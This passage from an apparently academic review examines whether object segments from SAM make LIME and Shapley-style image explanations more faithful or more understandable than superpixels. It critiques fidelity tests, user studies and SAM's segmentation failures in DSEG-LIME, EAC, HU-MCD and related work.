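On the deletion check, the gap of 28 between DSEG-LIME and the best superpixel method is far too wide to be due to chance, which could easily shift each count by 5. On the ordinary preservation check there is no such gap, and Watershed is slightly ahead.

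These two results are consistent if, as the second round's results suggested, the classifier can recognise most objects from any of several parts. Three superpixels on a dog's face may then pass the preservation check and fail the deletion check, while the whole dog passes both. But the whole dog would pass both even if the classifier relied only on the face, since hiding the dog also hides the face. A high deletion count therefore shows that the explanation contains what the classifier needs, but gives little indication of how much else the explanation contains.

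When Knab and colleagues changed the background behind the explanations, SLIC's preservation count fell from 74 to 36 and DSEG-LIME's from 77 to 63. SLIC's count probably fell further because fragments are recognisable on an odd background less often than whole objects are. The explanations and pictures were the same in both tests, so how much the choice of units matters for preservation depends heavily on the background.

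The remaining measure is incremental deletion, the area under the confidence curve up to the point where the label changes. Under plain LIME, DSEG-LIME's SAM segments scored 1.12, worse than SLIC's 0.81 and Watershed's 0.79. Under the three variants, they scored about 0.45 and beat every superpixel method, whose scores barely changed.

The scale of these numbers is also odd, because Quickshift scored 1.57 and the area under a curve of confidence against the fraction of the picture removed can't exceed 1. The horizontal axis probably counts removed units. If so, a method with large units scores well partly because it needs few steps.

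Knab and colleagues' tables don't include R² or any other measure of the surrogate's local fidelity. Such a measure would be the direct evidence that the surrogate closely reflects the classifier, which they write that their analysis confirms.

### Three more classifiers

Knab and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings they had used for EfficientNetB4 on ResNet-101, a vision transformer (ViT-384) and ConvNext, a more recent convolutional network. The table compares DSEG-LIME with whichever superpixel method did best on each check, again under plain LIME.

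| Classifier | Preservation, DSEG-LIME | Preservation, best superpixels | Deletion, DSEG-LIME | Deletion, best superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 77 | 79 | 72 | 44 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 | 42 | 56 | 40 |
| ViT-384 | 37 | 27 | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNext | 46 | 43 | 67 | 64 |

DSEG-LIME's lead on the deletion check shrinks from 28 pictures to 16, 8 and 3, and chance could easily produce a lead of 3. On the preservation check, it leads on three of the four classifiers, but its lead on ResNet-101 depends on the version of LIME. With SLIME, SLIC kept the label on 45 pictures and DSEG-LIME on 39.

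Knab and colleagues suggest that DSEG-LIME's advantage is less evident on networks such as ResNet because they take smaller pictures as input. Input size can't be the whole reason, because ViT-384 takes pictures of 384 by 384 pixels and DSEG-LIME's lead on the deletion check was half as large there as on ResNet-101. ViT-384 may also have left little room for improvement, since hiding SLIC's explanations already changed 74 labels.

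That figure is suspicious because those explanations covered only about 15% of the picture. They may have contained what the transformer needed, or a mean-colour patch of that size may change the label wherever it lies. Jain and colleagues found that hiding random superpixels affected transformers more than hiding random 16-by-16 squares, and they think this is probably because the superpixels were larger. To tell the two possibilities apart, we would have to hide a random region of equal size in each picture and count the label changes.

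### How much of the picture the explanation hides

Knab and colleagues report the compactness of explanations, apparently the share of the image that an explanation covers. DSEG-LIME's explanations were larger than those of any superpixel method on all four classifiers.

| Classifier | DSEG-LIME | Superpixel methods |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 17% | 12–15% |
| ResNet-101 | 22% | 13–17% |
| ViT-384 | 20% | 11–15% |
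| ConvNext | 23% | 15–19% |

Since larger explanations pass both checks more easily, the obvious suspicion is that DSEG-LIME wins because it hides more.

The averages don't support this very well. DSEG-LIME had its biggest lead over SLIC on EfficientNetB4, where the difference in size was smallest (17% against 15%). On ConvNext the difference was larger and the lead almost vanished. Among the superpixel methods on EfficientNetB4, Watershed covered less than SLIC and changed more labels. The experiments with other segmentation networks, which used EfficientNetB4 and 50 of the pictures, point the same way. These are the plain LIME results:

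| Segmenter | Preservation (of 50) | Deletion (of 50) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 43 | 34 | 34% |
| SAM 2 | 39 | 34 | 16% |
| SLIC | 37 | 21 | 15% |

DETR's explanations covered twice as much of the image as SAM 2's but changed the same number of labels. SAM 2's explanations covered about as much as SLIC's and changed 13 more labels, or 9 more with the LIME variants. SAM 2's advantage over SLIC therefore does not come only from hiding more pixels.

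Superpixel and object-segment explanations can cover the same area on average and still differ greatly in size in individual pictures. LIME's explanations here contained at most three units, and three of 21 equal-sized units cover 14% of the picture, close to the averages for superpixels. So a superpixel explanation has roughly the same size whatever the picture shows, while an object segment is as large as its object.

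Suppose an airliner fills 25% of one photo and a snorkel fills 5% of another. Object segments that hide each object completely cover 15% of the frame on average. Superpixels that cover 14% of each photo can hide the snorkel, but at least 11% of the frame still shows the airliner, and the classifier may well recognise it from that. If it does, the object segments pass the deletion check on both photos and the superpixels pass only on the snorkel, even though the average areas are nearly the same.

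The limit of three units therefore puts superpixels at a disadvantage whenever the object is large, even if their scores are perfectly accurate. When an explanation covered less than 5% of the picture, Knab and colleagues added segments until it reached that size, but they had no matching rule that let superpixels grow to the size of the object.

A semantic segment that fits the object spares the user from guessing how many superpixels to display. This makes it easier to choose the size of the explanation, but it doesn't show that SAM's borders match what the classifier responds to. A superpixel method could get much of this benefit by adding units until the label changes.

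### Explain Any Concept's tables

Sun and colleagues claimed in 2023 that SAM segments make explanations more faithful. They compared EAC with other methods on a ResNet-50, using insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet and COCO. The other methods in the table below worked on superpixels. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and for a reference input, and traces it back through the network. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression.

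| Measure | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| COCO, insertion | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| COCO, deletion | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

EAC scores best in every row of Sun and colleagues' table, but by less than they report. They call DeepLIFT the second-best method and give EAC insertion leads of 8.2 points on ImageNet and 5.2 on COCO. In their table, LIME scores above DeepLIFT on both datasets, so EAC's leads are 6.8 and 4.4 points. On deletion, EAC leads the next best method by 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO.

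The reported standard deviations are small, 0.005 to 0.041 for EAC. They measure how much the average varied over three runs, which reflects random sampling, so we can't use them to judge whether a lead of 0.4 points would hold on a different set of images.

EAC differs from the other methods in both its units and how it scores them. In the same table, LIME and KernelSHAP both use superpixels, but their insertion scores differ by 12 points on ImageNet and 24 on COCO, and both gaps are larger than EAC's lead over LIME. Scoring alone could therefore produce a difference of the size that Sun and colleagues found between EAC and the superpixel methods.

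Sun and colleagues also built units by applying erosion and dilation, two simple image-processing operations, to the pixel maps of DeepLIFT and two similar methods. These variants reached insertion scores of only about 15 on ImageNet, while the ordinary superpixel versions of the same methods scored between 65 and 75. The low scores are mostly evidence that erosion and dilation were a poor way to build units, though Sun and colleagues take them as a sign that SAM is better at finding concepts.

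Their ablation of the surrogate, which kept the SAM segments throughout, offers a rough way to separate units from scoring. The Shapley values of a linear model are simply its coefficients, so the version with a plain linear surrogate is close to running LIME on SAM segments. We can set its insertion scores beside those of superpixel LIME from the main table:

| Method | ImageNet, insertion | COCO, insertion |
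|---|---|---|
| Superpixels, LIME (main table) | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| SAM segments, linear surrogate (ablation) | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| SAM segments, EAC's surrogate (ablation) | 81.8 | 87.1 |

On this reading, replacing superpixels with SAM segments gains 1.5 points on ImageNet and loses 4 on COCO. Replacing the linear surrogate with EAC's gains 4 points on ImageNet and 12 on COCO. Much of EAC's advantage would then come from its scoring.

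The evidence for this is weak, because the two tables come from separate runs with different scores for EAC. Its deletion score on ImageNet is 23.8 in the main table and 12.5 in the ablation, and its insertion score on COCO is 83.4 in one and 87.1 in the other. Differences of 1.5 or 4 points between the tables could easily come from whatever changed between the runs. The comparison within the ablation is safer, and there EAC's surrogate also improved the deletion score, but only from 14.1 to 12.5 on ImageNet and from 14.4 to 13.7 on COCO.

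### EAC and DSEG-LIME on the same pictures

Knab and colleagues compared the two methods directly on 50 pictures, with a ResNet as the classifier.

| Method | Preservation (of 50) | Preservation, different background (of 50) | Deletion (of 50) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 35 | 1 | 38 | 11% |
| DSEG-LIME | 20 | 10 | 27 | 25% |
| LIME with SLIC | 21 | 7 | 18 | 16% |
| LIME with Quickshift | 12 | 4 | 20 | 14% |
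| LIME with Watershed | 19 | 8 | 18 | 13% |

EAC did much better than DSEG-LIME on the two ordinary checks, preservation and deletion, while covering less than half as much of the picture. Its smaller explanations can't be the reason, since they make both checks harder. Both methods use SAM, but EAC beat DSEG-LIME by 15 pictures on preservation and 11 on deletion, while DSEG-LIME beat the best superpixel method by only 7 on deletion and did slightly worse on preservation. How a method processes and scores SAM's masks seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses them.

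The methods differ in their surrogates, their number of samples and their treatment of nested masks, so the table doesn't show what causes EAC's lead. Knab and colleagues say this lead is expected on a ResNet because EAC uses the network's internal representations. They add that DSEG-LIME improves markedly with more samples, though their tables contain no figures for this. If it does, part of the gap is noise in DSEG-LIME's scores.

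The results with the different background are hard to explain. EAC's explanations kept the label on 35 pictures with the usual fill but on only one with the other background, while DSEG-LIME's count fell from 20 to 10. Perhaps EAC's smaller explanations leave more room for the background to affect the classifier, or perhaps the evaluation code handled EAC's output differently. Either way, EAC's apparent superiority depends on which check is used.

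### Whether segmentation matters more than scoring

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation and smoothing matter more than scoring, whereas scoring made a large difference in EAC. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from what the experiments varied.

They broke existing methods into separate steps and recombined the steps into more than 300 pipelines, which they tested on 1,000 ImageNet images and three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The pipelines segmented images with either a 7 by 7 grid of squares or SLIC with 49 centres, so the number of units was about the same. Five formulas turned the classifier's outputs into scores, including LIME's regression, Shapley-style weights and the averaging used in RISE.

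Their measure, Symmetric Relevance Gain, is the gap between two confidence curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. A larger gap is better. Blücher and colleagues found this combined measure to be the most stable.

| Scoring formula | Grid | SLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 |
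| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 |

These figures are percentages averaged over all sampling methods. They are for pipelines that blur the edges of the hidden regions with a Gaussian filter and give each unit one score. I leave out the fifth formula because it ran with fewer sampling methods. Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula moves the result by at most 1.2. Smoothing, which spreads each unit's score across the borders with its neighbours, adds another 1.8 points to LIME on the grid and 0.8 on SLIC.

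So their conclusion holds for the formula, but scoring also includes the choice of which pictures to show the classifier, and this mattered far more. With random samples, LIME averaged 6.8 with 50 samples, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with 4,000 or more. The low average with 50 samples is expected, since 49 units and an intercept make 50 coefficients, one for every sample. Random samples also beat the scheme that resembles KernelSHAP's default, which starts with pictures that have nearly everything showing or nearly everything hidden. For the SHAP formula with 4,000 or more samples, random samples averaged 24.0 and the KernelSHAP-like scheme 18.8. This may be why KernelSHAP did so badly in the comparison with EAC, though the sample sizes there may have differed.

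Pihlgren and Främling tested no segmentation network, so their result doesn't extend to SAM. It shows that borders can matter when the number of units is roughly constant, at least on photographs. On scanned documents, a plain grid had beaten SLIC, but with far fewer units. Replacing squares with colour patches gained about 2.5 points on their measure, and nobody knows whether replacing colour patches with objects would gain as much.

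They also doubt whether such measures can compare different kinds of explanation map, because people read a large highlighted region differently from a detailed heat map. Their test also poses a technical problem for object segments. It removes a tenth of the picture at each step, and when many pixels have the same score, it removes them in an arbitrary order. If a dog fills 35% of the picture and has a single score, the test removes it over four steps, in pieces that have no ranking in the explanation.

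### Classifiers whose reasons are known

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid deletion tests by building a classifier designed to use features they chose. They set the network's weights by hand because, they argue, a network trained on artificial data can reach full accuracy while ignoring some of the features its designers intended it to use. In their example, a trained network classified every training picture correctly but used only the objects at the edge and ignored those in the centre.

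In their main set-up, the pictures contain uniformly coloured patches on a plain background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Every pixel in a patch matters equally. An explanation scores well if most of the importance it assigns falls on pixels that the network uses and if it covers most of those pixels.

With SAM's segments, LIME passed at both pass marks that Zhang and colleagues used. With Felzenszwalb's superpixels it failed at 0.5, and with Quickshift's it failed at 0.6. This test gives better evidence than a deletion count because its correct answer doesn't depend on how deleted pixels are filled in or on a second network.

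However, this test covers only a special case. The network uses whole patches by construction, so units that follow whole patches are bound to suit it. If a real classifier recognised a dog by its muzzle, SAM's outline of the whole dog would include many irrelevant pixels. The test confirms that object segments help when a classifier relies on whole objects. The other experiments were supposed to determine whether real classifiers do.

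### Isolating the effect of the units

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its method, LIMA, ranks the units by a greedy search that starts with nothing visible and repeatedly reveals the unit that most improves an objective, while placing the least useful units at the bottom of the ranking. The objective mainly rewards sets of units that keep the network's internal representation close to the target when shown and move it away from the target when hidden. Two minor terms reward confident predictions and discourage redundant units.

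In an appendix, Chen and colleagues change only the segmenter, from SLICO (a version of SLIC) to SAM, and keep the same objective and search. Neither segmenter is better throughout, but when SAM masks are too large, more of the picture must be revealed before the network recognises it. For example, if the network needs only a dog's head, which fills 5% of the picture, superpixels can reveal the head first, whereas a single mask of the whole dog, filling 40%, reveals the head only along with the rest of the body.

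This also suggests why insertion scores can favour either kind of unit. A large mask takes up more of the axis than a superpixel if the curve is drawn against the number of pixels revealed, but the dog counts the same as a single superpixel if it is drawn against the number of units. Sun and colleagues describe revealing the concepts one at a time, which would favour EAC if their axis counts concepts.

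Nobody seems to have independently repeated the main experiment of either DSEG-LIME or EAC. A test that isolated the effect of the units would need four things to be equal in every picture:

- the area that the explanation covers
- the number of units
- the method of scoring, including the number of samples
- the fill

Knab and colleagues matched all four factors except area in their main test, though they matched the unit counts only approximately. Sun and colleagues matched none of the four explicitly when they compared EAC with superpixel methods. A fair comparison would also need the same pictures and classifiers, which rules out comparing tables from different runs.

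Matching the area in each picture is the awkward part, because units come in fixed sizes. One solution is to plot the classifier's confidence against the area hidden and compare the curves wherever they reach the same area. Another is a control region, as in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026). That study concerns networks that estimate from ultrasound films of the heart how much blood it pumps out with each beat. The researchers erase a region and record how far the estimate moves, then do the same with an equal area elsewhere. Their measure of use is the difference:

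$$u = |EF_{abl} - EF_0| - |EF_{ctl} - EF_0|$$

EF₀ is the original estimate, EF_abl is the estimate after erasing the region in question, and EF_ctl is the estimate after erasing the control region. The same correction is applied to the region that the explanation highlights.

The deletion check could use this idea. Suppose that hiding DSEG-LIME's explanations changes 72 labels and hiding random regions of the same sizes changes 40, and that the counts for SLIC are 39 and 15. (The two random-region counts are invented.) Subtracting the random-region counts leaves 32 and 24, so DSEG-LIME's lead shrinks from 33 pictures to 8. If hiding random regions changed almost no labels with either method, the lead would stay close to 33. Kumar and Ahuja propose a related check for concept-based explanations, in which a measure of faithfulness should give worse scores as more of the explanation becomes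 random. They found that earlier surrogate-based measures fail this check.

Holding the scoring fixed is easier in principle, but some scoring methods can't use SAM's masks directly. *ShapBPT* (2026) computes Owen values, an extension of Shapley values for players in nested groups. It needs a tree that repeatedly splits the image and its regions in two, and SAM's overlapping masks don't form one. The paper outlines a way to build such a tree by painting the masks from largest to smallest, so that small objects end up on top, then merging neighbouring regions step by step. It leaves to future work a comparison, using the same scoring, with a tree built from the image's colours and shapes.

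Choosing a fair fill for removed regions may be the hardest condition to satisfy, because the same fill can leave the silhouette of an object segment visible but rarely does so for scattered superpixels. A fair test would therefore repeat the comparison with several fills, including inpainting, and the result would be trustworthy only if the ranking of the segmenters stayed the same.

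## What people make of object-level explanations

People prefer explanations made of semantic segments by a wider margin than most fidelity tests would suggest. The papers that introduced EAC and DSEG-LIME each report a user study in which participants clearly preferred the SAM-based explanations to older ones.

### Two preference studies

Sun and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from ImageNet and 100 from COCO. For each picture they made eight explanations, one with EAC and seven with other methods, and shuffled them. The judges were six graduate students in related fields with about 15 minutes of training. Each picture went to three judges chosen at random, who each picked the explanation they found most understandable. Each judge made 100 choices in about 45 minutes, or about 27 seconds per picture.

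At least two of the three judges agreed on 184 of the 200 pictures. Random choices would have produced such agreement on only about a third of the pictures, so the judges clearly shared some standard. They chose EAC on 137 of the 184. DeepLIFT came next with 13, and LIME on superpixels got 3. The paper's text lists seven for the runner-up, but that is DeepLIFT's count for COCO alone. The judges were not offered CRAFT, a concept-based method that Sun and colleagues included in their fidelity tests.

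In one example, a picture of a train, EAC showed the train. Three of the other methods left a few scattered pixels visible, three left a fragment of the picture, and one left the whole picture. Some of the votes may therefore reflect how much of the picture each method showed rather than the shape of its units.

Knab and colleagues used more people and fewer pictures, recruiting 59 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 28 more from around their research group. Each person saw 20 of the 100 test pictures. Each picture came with the label that EfficientNetB4 had predicted and five LIME explanations in random order, one per segmenter. Participants ranked the five by how well they explained the label, from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective).

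| Segmenter | Average rank (5 is best) | Ranked first, out of 1,740 |
|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | 4.16 | 1,042 |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 253 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 |

The 4.16 is an average rank relative to the other four explanations, not a score out of five. Ranks 1 to 5 always add up to 15, so the five averages would too, even if people had found every explanation useless. DSEG-LIME came first in 60% of the rankings.

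Knab and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁸⁰ for every difference between DSEG-LIME and a superpixel method. They apparently treated the 1,740 rankings as independent, although the rankings come from 87 people looking at the same 20 pictures. The differences are large enough that this hardly affects the conclusions about those pictures, but the relevant sample size for generalizing to other pictures is closer to 20.

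People's ranking of the segmenters also differs from their order in the fidelity tests. In the preservation check, the label stayed the same for more of the 100 pictures with Watershed than with any other segmenter, but people ranked Watershed fourth of five.

### What a preference can show

People asked which picture best explains "airplane" will probably choose the one that shows the whole airplane and nothing else. They can do this by knowing what an airplane looks like, without knowing anything about EfficientNetB4, so they would probably make the same choice whether the classifier relied on the wings, the tail or the runway.

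Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether their students named snow as a possible cue for the wolf classifier. That question has a right answer, unlike asking which explanation they preferred. Students asked for a preference would probably have chosen an outline of the animal over the correct explanation, a patch of snow.

Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, so they also ran fidelity tests. But fidelity tests involve no people, and participants in a preference study don't have to learn anything about the classifier, so an explanation can do well on both without its readers learning anything. For example, if a classifier labels a photo "Labrador" and the explanation outlines the dog, most readers would already have guessed that the classifier relied on the dog.

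People may not know which parts of a picture help them most to recognise it. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Some participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by relevance and put the pieces of the main object first. Others tried to name the scene as the segments appeared one by one. They needed fewer segments when the order came from an explanation of a neural network, which drew more on the surroundings, than when it came from people. Müller and colleagues caution that sorting segments by hand may not reflect what people use when they recognise a scene.

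### HU-MCD and the matching test

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, gave their participants a task with right and wrong answers. Their method, HU-MCD, finds concepts for a whole class much as ACE does, but with SAM's segments in place of superpixels:

1. SAM segments 400 training pictures of the class. HU-MCD keeps the finest division it can get from masks that cover at least 1% of the picture.
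2. Each segment goes through the classifier, a ResNet-50, by itself. The mask travels through the network along with the picture, and each layer discards the values that depend only on hidden pixels.
3. A clustering algorithm groups segments that produce similar features near the end of the network. The number of groups is the average number of segments per picture.
4. For each group, HU-MCD finds the few directions in feature space along which its members mostly lie. These directions define the concept.

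Grobrügge and colleagues adjusted the masking in two ways for SAM. The original version pads the edge of the visible region with averages of nearby pixels, which would blur away the shape of a closely outlined car tyre. They start masking after the first layer instead, so the network sees a narrow band around each segment. They also slightly shrink any mask that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because a background segment would otherwise reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

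To score the concepts, HU-MCD splits the feature vector φ of a picture or segment into one part φ_c for each concept and a remainder φ_⊥ that no concept covers. With w as the last layer's weights for the class, the label's score before conversion to a probability is, apart from a constant,

$$w \cdot \phi = \sum_{c} w \cdot \phi_c + w \cdot \phi_\perp$$

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution. Like Shapley values, the contributions add up to a fixed total, but computing them doesn't require hiding combinations of regions. The remainder is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain.

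In the human study, each question showed a picture with one region highlighted and five groups of example regions, all from the same class. Participants had to pick the group the highlighted region belonged to. They also marked which groups they could recognise and described those in a word or two. The study compared HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, which HU-MCD extends. MCD has no segmenter and highlights blocks on a coarse grid. After Grobrügge and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks or scored below 20%, 41 participants from the recruitment site Prolific remained. Each answered five questions per method, giving 205 answers per method.

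| Method | Regions | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | SAM segments | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | Superpixels | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | Blocks on a grid | 31% | 50% | 38% |

A single random guess would be right 20% of the time. Participants could choose up to three groups when they were unsure, so accuracy by chance may be somewhat higher, but the same rule applied to all three methods. MCD did worst at matching because its concepts for a class looked so alike that people could recognise them but not tell them apart.

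The 27-point gap between HU-MCD and ACE is the closest thing to a scored comparison of semantic segments with superpixels. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM with making the concepts easier to distinguish. However, ACE also crops each superpixel, pads it with a mean colour, stretches it to the network's input size, and groups the results with a different algorithm. Running HU-MCD with SLIC superpixels and changing nothing else would show how much of the gap is due to SAM.

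The study reports the share of correct matches as "prediction accuracy", but participants never predicted anything about ResNet-50. They could match a highlighted zebra leg to a row of other zebra legs by eye. The network affects the result only through the grouping. If it treated zebra legs and fence posts as similar, HU-MCD would put them in one group, participants would struggle, and the score would fall even though the explanation was accurate. Networks therefore tend to score higher on this test when they group things the way people would.

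One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photos. Hands are easy to match and name, but the study didn't ask participants whether the classifier would still predict "tailed frog" without them, which a user would want to know.

### Tests of understanding

The most direct test of understanding is *forward simulation*, in which people study a classifier's behaviour and then guess its output on new pictures. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran such a test online in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, using heat maps made by tracing the output back through the network to the pixels. The maps helped people learn some of the features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that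 researchers should look beyond explanations of single pictures, a criticism that would apply to LIME with any segmenter.

*Spotting a classifier's bias* is another test with a right answer, and which explanation works best depends on what the classifier uses. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared heat maps for two classifiers, a biased one that relied on the background and one that told leaves apart by very fine features. The most detailed maps, computed pixel by pixel from the network's gradients, were the least useful for the first classifier and the most useful for the second. Two coarser methods, Grad-CAM and occlusion with a sliding patch, couldn't single out the details of the leaves, and people seemed to need longer to notice them. A semantic segment covering the whole leaf wouldn't help with the leaf classifier, however accurately it followed the edge.

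Researchers can also ask people to compare two cases. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced structured attention graphs, which show several sets of patches that each suffice for the label, and how the classifier's confidence changes when some patches are missing. Each of three groups of participants saw either the graphs or one of two kinds of heat map. They answered each question before and after seeing the explanation, so the change in their answers measured what they had learned from it. The graphs improved people's understanding of the classifier. They seem well suited to objects that a classifier can recognise from any of several parts, because a single outline of the object can't show those alternatives.

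One project can measure both preference and understanding. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which covers text rather than images, had 42 people rate concepts from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity, and pick the odd one out among four examples. It recruited 24 people separately for forward simulation. The odd-one-out task resembles HU-MCD's matching test, so of the three measures, only forward simulation tests whether people can predict what the model will do.

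We have found no study that compares semantic segments with superpixels on a test of this kind. A simple one could use a classifier with a known bias, such as the wolf classifier, and show one group of people explanations built from SAM segments, a second group explanations built from the same number of superpixels, and a third group only the predictions. Everyone would then guess the label for wolves on grass and huskies on snow. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct would take about 350 answers per group, or more if each person answers many questions. Participants could also rank the explanations afterwards, which would show whether they prefer the ones they learned from.

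### Objects and scenes

A preference for outlined objects may not carry over to labels such as "desert". Müller and colleagues tested this kind of difference with two older explanation methods. XRAI scores whole regions drawn by Felzenszwalb's method, and Grad-CAM produces a smooth heat map. In their first experiment, 24 people read a word such as "desert" and then saw a picture with all but the 5% that the explanation ranked highest blacked out. They pressed a key to say whether the picture matched the word.

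| Type of picture | Response time, XRAI | Response time, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 0.96 s | 0.98 s |
| Offices and dining rooms | 1.21 s | 0.94 s |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 1.14 s | 0.99 s |

People took longer with the regions on indoor scenes and landscapes, but not on objects. Across all their experiments, which also included ratings, Müller and colleagues found XRAI easy to interpret for objects but poor for scenes, and Grad-CAM the reverse. XRAI's regions follow colour, so the result doesn't transfer directly to SAM, but it suggests that a study of 20 pictures with mostly single-object labels could overstate how much people like units that follow objects.

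### How much detail people can use

SAM segments images at several levels, from whole objects down to small parts, and someone has to choose which to show. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, suggests that a moderate level of detail could help understanding. It also describes studies that support showing a simple explanation first and the details later.

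Too much detail slows people down. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), people took 70% longer on average with the structured attention graphs than with ordinary heat maps. An earlier version of the graphs took them 140% longer than having no explanation and didn't improve their answers. Their answers improved only after the researchers redesigned the display, so the results of testing units also depend on how the explanation presents them.

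DSEG-LIME's two rounds fit the advice to start simple. But participants in the ranking study saw only first-round explanations, so there is no evidence on whether the parts help anyone. Hasić's (2025) doctoral project, *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, which includes a SAM-based method, still lists the choice between higher and lower levels of abstraction as a research question. Forward simulation could settle that choice for a given classifier. Participants would guess the classifier's output after seeing the whole object and again after seeing the parts, and the researchers would record how long each guess took.

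## Errors and assumptions inherited from the segmentation model

Suppose a classifier gives the label "horse" a probability of f = 0.1 + 0.8w, where w is 1 if a small watermark is visible and 0 if it isn't. Most of the horse photos it was trained on came from one agency that watermarks its pictures, so its output depends on the watermark and not on the animal. In the photo whose classification we want to explain, the watermark lies on the horse's flank, and the segmenter returns three units: horse, grass and sky.

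The watermark appears and disappears with the horse, so the output is 0.9 in every perturbed picture with the horse and 0.1 in the rest. The Shapley values are 0.8 for the horse and zero for the grass and sky, and LIME gives the same scores apart from the slight effect of its penalty. LIME's surrogate has an R² of 1. The explanation passes the deletion check, because removing the horse lowers the probability of "horse" to 0.1, and the preservation check, because the horse alone keeps it at 0.9. A reader of these results will believe that the classifier recognises horses.

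The objection to semantic segments is that the segmentation determines which differences between classifiers can show up in an explanation. Suppose an image is divided into three units, and one contains both a horse and a watermark. Keeping or removing each unit gives only eight pictures, none of which shows the horse without the watermark or the watermark without the horse. A classifier that recognises horses could produce the same eight outputs as one that relies on the watermark, and LIME and Shapley values would then explain both classifiers in the same way. Better scoring can't help, because it would use the same eight outputs.

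If the watermark were a separate unit, it would score 0.8 and the rest of the horse would score zero. DSEG-LIME is unlikely to create that unit, because its size filter would discard a stamp of 20 by 20 pixels, and a larger stamp would become a child of the horse segment and get no score of its own in the first round.

Because the stamp is on the horse, the horse's score of 0.8 confirms what readers expected. If the stamp were on the grass, the grass would score 0.8 and most readers would wonder why. Superpixels would also reveal the problem more readily. If a photo of 500 by 375 pixels is divided into 21 superpixels of about 9,000 pixels each, the one with the stamp scores 0.8 and the rest of the horse scores zero, which is strange enough to make a reader look closely at that patch.

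### Objects that SAM misses

The segmenter works as intended in the horse example, but in practice SAM sometimes fails to outline an object at all. Knab and colleagues show a photo of a hermit crab that hardly stands out from the surrounding sand. EfficientNetB4 labels the photo "hermit crab" with a probability of 0.17. SAM returned one segment for the whole photo, so LIME could only compare the full photo with a blank one. When SLIC divided the photo instead, LIME produced an explanation that covered part of it.

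A single missing object can be hard to notice in a picture that SAM otherwise segments well, because filling the gaps between segments adds the object's pixels to a neighbouring unit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes tests in which SAM outlined the objects behind glass but not the glass itself. If a classifier recognises a vase by its glass, the explanation might highlight the tablecloth behind it.

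Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, studied SAM's poor segmentation of dense, branching objects and of objects whose texture resembles their surroundings. The crab is probably an example of the second kind. For branching objects, earlier tests had found an average Jaccard coefficient between SAM's masks and the true outlines of about 0.05 for retinal blood vessels and 0.2 for roads in satellite images, and Zhang and colleagues got similar results.

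They measured how branching an object is by the share of its pixels that lie close to its edge:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \frac{|C|}{|F|}$$

CPR is the fraction of an object's pixels that have a background pixel fewer than five steps away, counted horizontally and vertically. A solid square 100 pixels wide has a CPR of 0.15. A long blood vessel at most eight pixels wide has a CPR of 1.

The CPR measure was tested on vessel and road shapes taken from real masks, with different textures for the shapes and their backgrounds. The rank correlation between CPR and mask quality averaged −0.92 over six versions of SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a variant built for thin structures. In real images, the models also performed worse on objects with more branching. Further training on the hardest cases didn't solve the problem.

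Zhang and colleagues think these networks split branching objects into pieces because they process a picture in fixed-size squares. Most squares covering such an object contain mainly edges, so the network treats the branches as a texture. For a classifier that grades eye disease by the shape of the vessels, SAM would probably produce no vessel segment, and the explanation would attribute the vessels' effect to patches of the surrounding retina. DSEG-LIME is unlikely to do better than SAM did in these tests, because it gives SAM only a grid of points, while the tests gave it a box around each object and kept the best of its masks.

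### Surgery, X-rays and maps of the universe

Experts often divide a picture in ways that a general segmentation network never learned. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how well automatically drawn regions match the ones experts use. Three of their six datasets consist of images:

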